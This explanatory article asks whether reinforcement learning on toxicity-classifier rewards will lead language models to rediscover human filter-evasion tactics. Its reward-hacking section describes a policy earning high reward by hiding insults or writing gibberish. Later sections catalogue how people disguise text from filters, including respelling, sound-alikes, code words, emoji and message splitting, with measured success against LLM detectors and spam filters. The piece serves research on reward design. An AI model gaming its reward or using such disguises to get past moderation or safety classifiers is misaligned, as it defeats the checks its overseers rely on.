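# Will reinforcement learning rediscover the evasion tactics people use against content filters?

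## What are toxicity rewards, and what counts as evading one?

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful. Websites use these classifiers to filter comments, and people have long evaded them by, for example, swapping a letter for a digit or phrasing abuse politely. Researchers later began using the same classifiers to train language models to write less abuse. They score a model's outputs and train it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. A reward computed from a toxicity classifier's score is a toxicity reward, and the language model being trained is called the policy. The classifier makes mistakes in both uses, and people exploit them on purpose. Whether a policy will come to exploit them too, and with the same tricks, depends a good deal on how the score is converted into a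 reward.

### From text to score, and from score to decision

The most widely used classifier in this research is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it may well drive people out of the conversation. Jigsaw relies on crowd workers to turn that definition into numbers. According to ModsysML, a software project that reproduces Perspective's documentation, three to ten raters tag each comment, and the share who call it toxic becomes its label, so a comment that six out of ten raters call toxic gets 0.6. The classifier then learns to predict that share for new comments.

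*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes in the raw bytes of a text, groups neighbouring bytes into word-like pieces, passes them through a stack of transformer layers (the design behind most language models) and outputs a single value between 0 and 1. Older classifiers started from a fixed vocabulary, which copes badly with misspellings, emoji and obfuscation. The designers had evaders in mind from the start and wanted a model that handles such text better.

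A discussion on GitHub quotes an example from the documentation in which "You are an idiot" may score 0.8, meaning that eight in ten readers would find it toxic. The score estimates how many people would object, not how much the remark would hurt. Even the "eight in ten" reading holds only under an assumption. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a data set that is half toxic and half harmless, a mix found in no real comment section.

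Moderators use a threshold to turn a toxicity score into a decision. By default, the commenting software in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects any comment that scores above 0.8. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a widely used test of how readily language models produce abuse, counted everything above 0.5 as toxic. A comment that scores 0.7 is therefore toxic by the test's standard, but the commenting software would not reject it by default. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation altogether, because "the models make too many errors".

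A classifier makes two kinds of errors. A miss is a harmful text that it calls safe, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it calls harmful. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* gives an example of a false alarm from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, which scores "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" as 99.7 percent toxic. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

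Both error rates depend heavily on the kind of text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured them for five commercial moderation services. On long comments with openly abusive language, Perspective raised false alarms on 3.3 percent of the harmless texts and missed 20.9 percent of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection whose hateful statements mostly avoid slurs and swearing, false alarms fell to 1.2 percent and misses rose to 75.4 percent.

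The same audit also measured how well Perspective ranks statements, which matters more for training than for moderation. Given one hateful and one harmless statement drawn at random from ToxiGen, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83 percent of the time. Many of the hateful statements it misses therefore score below the threshold but still above the harmless ones. A website with a fixed cut-off can't use that ordering, but the usual toxicity reward can, because it is based on the raw score. A high miss rate thus somewhat overstates how poorly the reward detects implied toxicity, meaning harm that a text conveys through sarcasm, euphemism or insinuation.

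### Perspective API is about to close

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw offers no migration support and attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues count 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models.

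The closure means that nobody will be able to rerun the experiments that used Perspective as the reward. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which will let later researchers compare a new classifier with the old one. But a training run needs scores for text that the policy has just written, and no archive can provide those.

Toxicity scores published in different years may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without public version numbers. When researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way.

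### One step of training

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of the training loop in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. The policy, which is the model being trained, started as GPT-2 large, a small model by present standards. At each step, the policy receives the beginning of a sentence taken from the web and writes a continuation of at most 48 tokens (words or fragments of words). Perspective scores the continuation, and the reward is 1 minus that score. "You are an idiot", which scores 0.8, gets a reward of 0.2, and a pleasantry that scored 0.05 would get 0.95. An update then changes the policy's parameters so that text with a higher reward than expected becomes more likely and text with a lower one becomes less likely. The loop repeats with new prompts.

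Two update rules are common, PPO and GRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the probability of each output according to how much better or worse it scored than expected, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If four continuations score 0.2, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the average is 0.725, and the update makes the first less likely and the other three more likely. The update is the same whether the 0.95 went to a kind remark or to an insult that the classifier missed.

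Wu and colleagues also tried a version that gives a reward after every sentence, equal to the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. Over a whole output, these rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, so the total still depends only on the final toxicity score. But the feedback is more precise, because the penalty for a rude sentence is applied to that sentence.

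In most set-ups, the reward combines the score with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of the starting model. For every token the policy writes, the training code compares the probability that the policy gave it with the probability that the starting model would have given it. The more the policy favours a token that the starting model would have avoided, the larger the deduction, and researchers choose a weight that sets how much the deduction counts. Wu and colleagues include the penalty to keep the text fluent, which works because the starting model would almost never write gibberish. However, the penalty does not measure harm. GPT-2 can produce plenty of abuse in fluent English, and the penalty for it is small.

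The classifier stays fixed throughout the run, so its mistakes remain from the first step to the last. It was trained on comments that people wrote, not on the policy's outputs. Gehman and colleagues checked how much this matters by judging samples themselves. Their judgements matched Perspective's on 88 percent of 100 web documents and 80 percent of 100 texts from GPT-2. The samples are small and GPT-2 is old, but agreement was lower on GPT-2's text even before any training had pushed outputs toward the classifier's weak spots.

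### Reward hacking, and three ways to lower a score

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea an exact form. They compare the proxy reward, which the training uses, with the true reward, which the designers care about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

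$$J_{\text{proxy}}(A) > J_{\text{proxy}}(B) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(A) < J_{\text{true}}(B),$$

where $J$ is the reward a policy can expect to collect. Their example is a cleaning robot. The owner wants three rooms clean and cares about all of them equally, but the proxy pays only for the attic. A robot that cleans just the attic then beats a robot that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two rooms.

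Skalse and colleagues also prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is constant. No toxicity classifier ranks texts that well, so every toxicity reward in use is hackable. The theorem guarantees that a bad policy with a good score exists, but not that training will find it.

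What would getting there look like? Suppose the prompt describes a neighbour who has locked himself out for the third time this week, and the starting model's reply is "You are an idiot." Training pushes the toxicity score down, and there are three ways for it to fall:

- The policy writes something harmless, such as "Bad luck. Does anyone else have a key?" The insult is gone, and the low score is correct.
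- The policy writes something empty or broken: no reply at all, or "the the key of of". The insult is gone here too, along with everything else.
- The policy keeps the harm and hides it. "You are an id1ot" changes the spelling, and "Not the sharpest tool in the shed, are you?" drops the rude word. The neighbour will understand either one.

(A modern classifier may well catch both of those disguises. They stand in for whatever a given classifier happens to miss.)

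Evasion means keeping a harmful meaning readable while the classifier labels the text safe, so only the hidden insult counts. The broken reply is reward hacking, since it gets the reward without being a decent reply. It isn't evasion, because it no longer has a harmful meaning. The harmless reply is what the designers wanted.

All three look the same in a plot of the reward over training, because in each case the toxicity score falls and the reward climbs toward 1. To tell them apart, a person or a judge that does not share the reward classifier's blind spots has to read the outputs. Even then, the line between hiding an insult and softening it is not sharp. "That was not your finest hour" could be a veiled sneer or a milder, kinder remark, and careful readers will disagree about which.

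The standard measure can also rise when the policy has learned no evasion tricks. This measure is the evasion rate, the share of truly toxic texts that a classifier labels safe (many papers call it the attack success rate). Suppose a starting model writes 1,000 texts, 200 of them truly toxic, and the classifier misses 40. The evasion rate is 20 percent. After training, only 10 texts in 1,000 are toxic and the classifier misses 8 of them, so the evasion rate is 80 percent, even though the number of missed toxic texts has dropped from 40 to 8. This can happen because training removed the insults that the classifier could detect, and most of those that remain are ones it never could. Better evidence of learned evasion would be hidden insults that become more common than in the starting model, or that take forms it rarely used.

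### A person has a message, a policy has a reward

Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter needs the reader to understand it. Harmless text would drop the insult, and the reader couldn't follow garbled text, so the person has to disguise the insult while keeping it readable.

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the policy's reward consists of a toxicity score and a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Neither depends on whether anyone understands an insult, so a friendly sentence and a well-hidden insult get the same reward if they have the same score and drift equally far. The policy has no reader and no message to convey, and the closest thing to a message is the KL penalty, which pulls it back toward what the starting model would have written, including rude remarks.

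Other rewards can give a policy something much closer to a message to convey. For example, it might also earn reward for playing a convincing villain or for writing mockery when a user requests it. It would then lose part of the reward if it removed the harmful content or wrote nonsense, which puts it in nearly the same position as a person trying to get a message past a filter.

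## How do people disguise messages from content filters?

News reports in 2022 popularised the name "algospeak" for language that people alter to get it past a filter, such as "seggs" for sex and "unalive" for kill or die. The practice is much older than the name. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols of a similar shape ("n00b" for a newcomer), dates from the early internet. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) recounts two rival stories of its origin. In one, hackers respelled words so that keyword searches wouldn't turn up their pages. In the other, bulletin board users wanted to get around censorship in messaging systems. In both stories, a small change of spelling was enough to get past a program that looked for particular words.

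Classifiers have become harder to fool since then, and people have found more ways of trying. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort these by how a reader gets the hidden meaning back, and leave aside what the message is about and why anyone hid it. That suits a comparison with trained policies, because it applies to any text, whoever or whatever wrote it. Their scheme has 11 classes with 33 sub-types. Two annotators applied it to 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and marked 1,737 disguised expressions. (The sample deliberately includes many posts with likely code words, so it gives no estimate of how common disguise is on either platform.)

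### Keeping the word but changing its spelling

A surface disguise changes how a word is written without changing the word. "Id1ot" swaps a letter for a digit, "id*ot" replaces one with an asterisk, and "i d i o t" puts spaces between the letters. A letter from another alphabet can also look identical on screen but have a different character code. These disguises work because classifiers learn mostly from ordinary spellings. "Idiot" appears often in comments that raters called toxic, so a classifier learns to associate it strongly with a high toxicity score. "Id1ot" appears far less often, and a model with a fixed vocabulary will split the unfamiliar string into fragments that have little to do with insults.

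Readers need little effort to decode a disguised message. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) cites research showing that people can read scrambled words with some effort if the words are long enough, especially when the first and last letters stay in place. But it is hard to predict how much a writer can alter a word before it becomes unreadable. For *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), researchers asked crowd workers which of two altered versions of the same word was easier to read. The number of letters changed did not fully determine legibility, which also depends on the context, where in the word the changes fall and what the reader already knows.

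Sound-alikes keep a word's sound but change its spelling, as in "seggs" for "sex" and "not see" for "Nazi". They were the most common class in the 2,000 posts that Firoozfar and colleagues annotated, appearing in 331. A text classifier receives letters and no sound, so it has to learn the link between "seggs" and "sex" from examples of people using it that way. "Not see" is harder still to detect because both words are common. The reader has to sound out the phrase and needs enough context to notice that the literal meaning makes no sense.

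Emoji can work in either of these ways, or in neither. An emoji that replaces one letter inside a word is another respelling. The corn cob that TikTok users post to mean porn works by sound, since it stands for "corn", which rhymes with "porn". A picture of a brain in place of the word "brain" needs no explanation. How a classifier handles an emoji depends on how often its training text contained that emoji in that role.

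### Using a different word, or none

A code word is an ordinary word that a community uses in place of a filtered one. On TikTok, "accountant" can mean sex worker, and "panini" has meant the pandemic. These words are spelled normally and are harmless in nearly all of a classifier's training text, so giving "accountant" a high score would cause many false alarms. A classifier can score a code word correctly only if it uses the surrounding text or was trained on data that included the coded use.

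Code words can also be hard for readers to understand. Nothing in the spelling of "accountant" suggests sex work, so a reader must already know the convention or guess it from the rest of the post. Abbreviations such as "DV" for domestic violence are a little easier, because the initials narrow down the options.

People also use code words to hide harmful material. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' recommendation feeds on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. At least 11 percent of the videos contained coded vocabulary, of 13 types in all, in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech.

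Writers can also paraphrase without using a substitute word, by describing the thing ("that kind of content") or choosing a softer expression ("passed away"). When the hidden meaning is hostile, this is called implied toxicity, as in the remark about the sharpest tool in the shed. It exploits classifiers' reliance on openly abusive words, which Perspective's high miss rate on ToxiGen illustrated.

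Paraphrase needs no prior agreement between writer and reader, but the reader must be able to infer the meaning, and not every reader can. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied 13,780 heavily coded posts from 721,236 Reddit discussions about climate. General readers could recognise euphemistic labels, but seeing through misused scientific jargon took expertise. Expertise also lowered the estimated harm of the posts that misused jargon by 16.5 percent. A language model made the harm estimates, but they agreed substantially with expert consensus.

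Another tactic is to split a message into several shorter ones. Kaushik and Hasan (2026) describe it in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, a study of chat on a gaming platform with many child users. Roblox doesn't give researchers a feed of its chat, so they recorded the chat window of four games on video for 336 hours and converted the images to text, which gave them about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. The filter replaces offending text with hash marks, so users can see what it has blocked. The researchers then read 12,612 messages by 94 users whom the filter had already caught several times. Most often, these users spread the blocked content over several messages, sometimes splitting a single word. Others respelled it, rephrased it, abbreviated it or tried one variant after another until something got through.

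Splitting text across messages works because the filter scores one message at a time, while the other players read the whole chat. A toxicity reward normally scores the policy's entire output, so splitting wouldn't work in the training loop described earlier. It could work if the reward scored each turn of a conversation separately.

People also combine tactics, so they can create new disguises by mixing old methods. About 15 percent of the disguised expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues marked used more than one tactic. In one of their examples, a TikTok creator wrote "porn star" as three emoji, each of which conveyed its meaning in a different way.

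The same researchers asked GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI language model, to pick out the posts that contained coded language. When its instructions didn't describe the tactics, the model found 83 percent of the posts with emoji disguises and 80 percent of those with respellings. It found only 65 percent of the posts with sound-alikes, and 56 percent of those in which an ordinary word, number or abbreviation had a coded meaning.

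Describing all 11 classes in the instructions raised all of these figures, to 94 percent for respellings and 71 percent for reassigned words. It also raised the share of posts without coded language that the model wrongly flagged, from 7 to 10 percent. These figures measure whether the model noticed a code, not whether it would have judged the post harmful. Still, they suggest that a current model is more likely to notice a respelled word than an ordinary word given a second meaning.

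### Many people hide harmless things from filters they only suspect

The Roblox users knew that a filter had blocked them, but on most platforms people have to guess. In June and July 2022, interviewers asked 19 TikTok creators from the United States, Britain and Canada why they disguised words. Their videos dealt with sex education, LGBTQ life, books, comedy and other subjects that TikTok allows. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had a video taken down for harassment after writing out the word "harassment". The creator found that videos with a partly masked spelling stayed up. Others added the words "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing, hoping to stop an automatic check from treating the videos as nudity.

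Much of this was guesswork based on videos that had disappeared or attracted suspiciously few views. The creators had no way to properly test their belief that invented words such as "unalive" worked better than respellings, but it agrees with what Firoozfar and colleagues measured. Some also used disguises that a text-only classifier has no access to, such as whispering a risky word or replacing it with a gesture. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) proposes a classification of TikTok tactics that covers speech and video as well as writing.

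Nineteen people recruited because they used algospeak can't show how common complaints about censorship are. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people in the United Kingdom who had posted on TikTok. About 13 percent said the platform had removed something they posted, and 14 percent believed it had suppressed a post, leaving it up but showing it to few people. Respondents with disabilities reported more of both, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they posted on controversial topics. Respondents of mixed ethnicity also reported more suppression (33 percent, compared with 12.5 percent of white respondents), but there were only 21 of them.

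On average, respondents agreed that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about minority experiences and social justice movements, but did not think that the published rules forbid these posts. Respondents' beliefs often had little to do with their own experiences. For example, non-binary respondents were more likely than men to think that the algorithm censors social justice content, but did not report significantly more removals of it. The survey did not ask whether respondents disguised words in response to censorship, so it measures the suspicion that leads to algospeak but not the use of algospeak.

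Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, counted the disguises directly in Chinese videos that retell the plots of films. These videos were a promising place to look because they often involve violence and have captions built into the picture. Zhao collected 200,913 of them from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also had accounts on Douyin. Zhao extracted the captions with image-recognition software, then used a language model to find words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters. A manual check left a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80 percent of the channels and 15 percent of the videos used at least one. Both figures are minimums, because the method ignores emoji, omitted words and ordinary code words.

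Even so, the creators mostly wrote plainly. They disguised words connected with killing, the most heavily disguised topic, only 5.5 percent of the time. The disguise also made little difference to viewers, since the narrator still said the word aloud and only the caption changed.

Creators disguised "first" and "most" about 10,000 times, apparently because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims about products, even though most of the videos advertised nothing. In the 498 videos with a built-in advertisement, they altered such words 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent in other videos that the same channels posted on the same days. They altered words about police and drugs less often.

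Zhao concludes that people's beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than the moderation itself does. Zhao restored the original words in a sample of the captions and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check for sensitive terms. Of 171 words that creators had altered, the tools flagged 61. One tool also flagged 947 terms and the other 3,116, most of which creators had left unaltered. A vice president of Douyin has said that the ban on some frequently avoided words is a rumour, and that the restrictions apply only to online selling. Outsiders can't check that claim, and creators evidently don't rely on it.

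People also disguise words to keep political posts online. Hosny and Nasef (2025), in *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, collected Arabic posts from Facebook to study how users kept pro-Palestinian messages online, both during the evictions in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of Jerusalem in May 2021 and in the war that began in October 2023. They mapped the most common techniques and keywords and found that these varied by region. *What Happens When Your Voice Is Algorithmically Silenced?* (2025), their summary for general readers, mentions breaking words into syllables and altering the Arabic script. Many users had reported that Facebook deleted their posts or quietly limited who could see them, and the study documents how people responded. It does not test which spellings Facebook's classifier would have caught.

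Much of what people disguise in these field studies is not evasion in the strict sense, which requires a harmful meaning. A sex educator who writes "seggs" uses the same technique as a bully who respells an insult, but a classifier is right to give the educator's post a low score. Counting disguises therefore overstates how much harm gets past a filter. A tactic can also be popular without being effective, because people repeat what they believe works, often without ever learning how their text scored, whereas a policy in training gets a score for every output.

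### How much disguise can a reader take?

Each further change to a message may help it past the filter, but it also risks losing readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure both effects at once. They describe the writer's problem as choosing an amount of disguise, $d$, that makes the following product as large as possible:

$$U(d)\,\bigl(1 - D(d)\bigr)$$

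Here $U(d)$ is the share of readers who still understand the message and $D(d)$ is the probability that the filter flags it. Suppose that after two words are altered, 90 percent of readers still understand the message and the filter flags it half the time, so the product is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If altering four words cuts the flagging rate to 10 percent but leaves only 30 percent of readers able to understand, the product is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The lighter disguise is better, even though the filter flags it five times as often. A toxicity reward on its own has no term for whether readers still understand the message.

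The researchers expect $U(d)$ to fall along an S-shaped curve:

$$U(d) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(d - \beta)}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how steeply understanding falls as disguise increases, and $\beta$ is the amount of disguise at which exactly half the readers still understand the message. The researchers call this threshold the point of Majority Understandable Modulation, where "modulation" means disguise. It depends on what the writer and readers have in common, so members of a close-knit forum can understand far more heavily disguised messages than the general public can.

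To find such thresholds, they wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each containing a common piece of COVID-19 misinformation, and confirmed that GPT-4o classified all of them as misinformation. They then had GPT-4o list the six words in each sentence that had contributed most to its classification. A researcher altered those words one by one, starting with the most important, to create five levels of disguise, from about 10 to about 50 percent of the sentence. Repeating this with seven strategies produced 700 items. The strategies were respelling a word as a non-word, respelling it as another real word, abbreviating it, replacing it with an emoji, paraphrasing it, substituting a code word, and imitating its sound. For example, one sentence contains the claim that masks deprive the brain of oxygen, and by the fifth level emoji replace "wear", "mask", "brain", "oxygen" and "die".

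Seven language models then took two tests. In the detection test, a model had to decide whether each statement contained misinformation, and the majority of three tries counted. In the understanding test, the model had to restore the original words, and a statement passed if the restored words were at least 95 percent similar to the originals. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of results and read off the halfway points. They report the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in most detail:

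| Strategy | Altered words at which half the statements pass the detector | Altered words at which the model recovers the meaning only half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelled as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Imitated sound | 5.2 (beyond the range tested) | not reached |
| Respelled as a non-word | not reached | not reached |

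Code words were the most effective disguise and among the hardest to understand. An average of 2.7 code words got half the statements past the detector, and four got about 80 percent past, but with just one, readers correctly recovered the original only 40 percent of the time. Respellings that produced a non-word stayed readable at every level of alteration, but the detector caught more than 80 percent of the statements even when five words were altered. Substitutions such as "3" for "e" are so common online that a language model's training data contains many of them.

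An evader needs to alter a statement enough that it usually gets past the detector, but little enough that most readers still understand it. In the table, this is possible where the second number is larger than the first. Within the levels tested, that happens only for words respelled as other real words, between 4.2 and 4.6 alterations. This range is too narrow to be reliable, because each curve is fitted to six points and the understanding curve for this strategy fits only moderately well. With code words, emoji and paraphrase, GPT-4o-mini stopped understanding the statements well before it stopped detecting the misinformation.

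The other six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Detection fell significantly as disguise increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding fell in 33. The choice of strategy mattered more than the choice of model. Code words needed the fewest alterations to defeat detection in all seven models, with halfway points between 1.7 and 2.7 for the six models other than GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, the main results give 2.7 and an appendix gives 3.7. The lower figure fits better with the report that four code words got 80 percent of statements through, but code words needed the fewest alterations with either figure.

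These results may not fully carry over to abuse, because misinformation is an awkward stand-in for toxicity. A sentence is misinformation because of what it claims, and it may no longer make a recognisable claim once code words replace its subject, whereas an insult can stay obviously hostile without its key word. The researchers also invented the disguises instead of collecting ones that people use, and altered the most incriminating words first. A writer who doesn't know which words those are would probably need to change more words.

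The understanding test was especially strict for paraphrase, because readers failed if they couldn't name the exact word that had been replaced. A reader may understand "that kind of content" without being able to name that word. The low threshold therefore probably underestimates how well people understand paraphrase.

The main limitation is that all the readers were language models. In the comparison above, the same model was both reader and detector, so the reader had no information that the detector lacked. Real code words depend on readers having such information. Regular members of a forum know what "accountant" means there, while the classifier may lack that information. According to the researchers, shared knowledge of this kind raises the threshold $\beta$, so people who already know a code should be able to follow a message well past the point where these models no longer could.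 The experiment did not measure how much further they would get.

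## What happens to human tactics when the filter responds?

A disguise that gets past a filter may stop working once the filter's developers notice it. Email spam provides the longest record of how people respond. Collectors have saved spam continuously since 1998, and researchers can still run old versions of a popular filter on it.

### Spammers dropped some techniques and kept others

The first filters that learned from examples did not change much. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes an early Microsoft filter that was trained on mail 20 users had labelled by hand, then left unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. As filters spread, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add. By 2007, Microsoft's Hotmail service was asking more than 100,000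 volunteers a day to label a message so it could keep retraining its filter.

Between 2003 and 2004, one trick for hiding words from the filter nearly disappeared from spam sent to Hotmail, while another became more common. Both used HTML, the code that tells a mail program how to display a message. The first trick replaced a letter with its numeric code, which the mail program turned back into a letter on the screen. It appeared in 5 percent of the spam in 2003 and almost none a year later. Legitimate mail rarely encodes an ordinary letter that way, so the code was evidence of spam. The second trick broke up a word with invisible tags, and it grew from 7 to 15 percent of spam in the same year. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

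Most of the long-run evidence comes from SpamAssassin, a free filter that applies hundreds of rules to each message. Each rule checks for one feature, such as a subject line in capitals, and adds points if that feature is present. By default, the filter marks a message as spam if it reaches about 5 points. Since each rule corresponds roughly to one technique, researchers can run the filter on old mail and measure how common each technique was in each month.

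In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb found that some spam techniques went extinct, with their use falling to zero or nearly zero, while others co-existed with the filter, meaning spammers kept using them despite a rule against them. The remaining techniques fluctuated or mixed these patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008) on 169,274 messages collected between 2003 and 2007. They classified 51 percent of techniques as extinct, 31 percent as co-existing and 18 percent as mixed, compared with Pu and Webb's 48, 13 and 39 percent.

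The close match on extinction may be a coincidence. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which count a technique as extinct even if it hardly ever appeared. Their criteria for co-existence are also lenient, since a technique that appeared in a tiny share of messages every month would qualify.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, took the filter's own history into account. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. They then compared how common each technique was before and after the release that first detected it. Most techniques became rarer, but some became more common:

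| Technique | First detected | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of a Microsoft Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ending in digits | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name suggests a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
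| Sending computer gives a string of numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Most of the techniques that died out were easy to give up. A spammer can correct a date or stop writing in capitals without changing what the message offers. Of the ten persistent techniques that Calais Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving one. A likely reason they persisted is that spammers sent much of their mail from other people's infected computers. According to Goodman and colleagues, at least one supplier rented these out for $3 a month each. To avoid the filter's rules, spammers would have had to give up these cheap machines or reconfigure them. The persistence of these five techniques is weak evidence about disguised wording, because it mostly shows that spammers kept using the same equipment.

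### Many spammers did not react at all

Spammers could read SpamAssassin's public rules, but often seem not to have bothered. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, followed a single rule in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005). It matched an odd format in the lines that separate the parts of a message. That format appeared in 17 percent of the project's spam collection and in no legitimate mail. The rule became public in May 2004 and part of an official release that September. It stayed about equally effective for the first four months, then declined slowly, but still matched a good portion of spam a year after publication. Mason guessed that many spammers used pirated bulk-mail software and couldn't get updates, and that SpamAssassin's users were a less tempting target than AOL's.

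Spammers reacted much faster at Hotmail, which was a tempting target and where they could check whether they had beaten the filter. They could open their own accounts and send themselves test messages until one got through. Goodman and colleagues report that some new filtering techniques worked well on years of old mail, but spammers adapted within a week of their introduction.

The result was a mixture of old and new spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that the newest filter release matched the most rules in only about 60 percent of the spam from 2010, while older releases matched the most in the rest. About a fifth of current spam was of a "classical" type that every release since 2002 had detected fairly well. The researchers suggest that these messages simply use words like "Viagra" without disguise.

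Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, extended the record to 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013. They measured features of the messages directly instead of relying on a filter's rules. Long lists of copied recipients were common from 1999 to 2004 and rare by 2011. The researchers suggest that filters had begun to count recipients and people had grown wary of such messages. Other features rose and fell repeatedly. Spam containing HTML pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, and spam containing links peaked in 2004, 2008 and 2012.

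These swings suggest that spammers often rotated among techniques rather than inventing ever subtler ones. Goodman and colleagues could not determine which was happening, but their tests also point toward rotation. When they ran old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to how well the filters did. Yet a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on spam from a few weeks earlier. Spam therefore kept changing without clearly becoming harder to detect. Wang and colleagues conclude that spammers became more sophisticated, but their evidence is largely about routing. Messages passed through about two computers on their way to the recipient in 1998 and almost eight in 2013.

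### Counting techniques with the filter's own rules

A rule can stop matching even though spammers still use the tactic behind it. One SpamAssassin rule matches four particular misspellings of "Viagra". If spammers switch to a fifth, the rule's count falls to zero and the technique looks extinct, even though spammers are still misspelling the word. Irwin and Friedman suspect that much of the apparent extinction is of this kind. Between the two versions of SpamAssassin they compared, the number of rules fell from 795 to 746, and only 383 rules appeared in both. It is therefore safe to call a specific form, such as one misspelling, extinct, but not a whole family of tactics, such as surface disguise.

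The way developers choose which techniques to write rules for also exaggerates how much spammers reacted. They write a rule when a technique is common, and unusually common techniques tend to become less common even if nobody is responding to the filter. For example, a prolific spammer might retire. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that new rules mostly targeted types of spam that made up at least 10 percent of the total, so rarer disguises may never have had a rule and would not appear in these counts.

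The clearest apparent reaction by spammers in their data may have another cause. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. They infer that spammers quickly abandoned their earlier tactics. However, Wang and colleagues, who used the same archive, report its owner's explanation for a large spike in 2006. One of the bait addresses that collected the spam accepted mail for any name at its domain, and it received more and more spam, mostly duplicates, until the owner shut it off. The loss of that address could explain some of the sudden change in 2007.

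Irwin and Friedman's collection has the opposite bias. About 40 percent of it came from a school network where another filter had already removed some spam, so it overrepresents spam that got past that filter. Bait addresses avoid this survivorship bias because they also collect spam that a filter would have stopped.

### Banned tags on Instagram

Spammers mostly advertise to strangers, but the people affected by Instagram's restrictions on tags that promote eating disorders wanted to find one another. Instagram blocked searches for some tags and added warnings to others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users respelled the restricted tags, as in the paper's title, producing hundreds of variants that became more complex over time.

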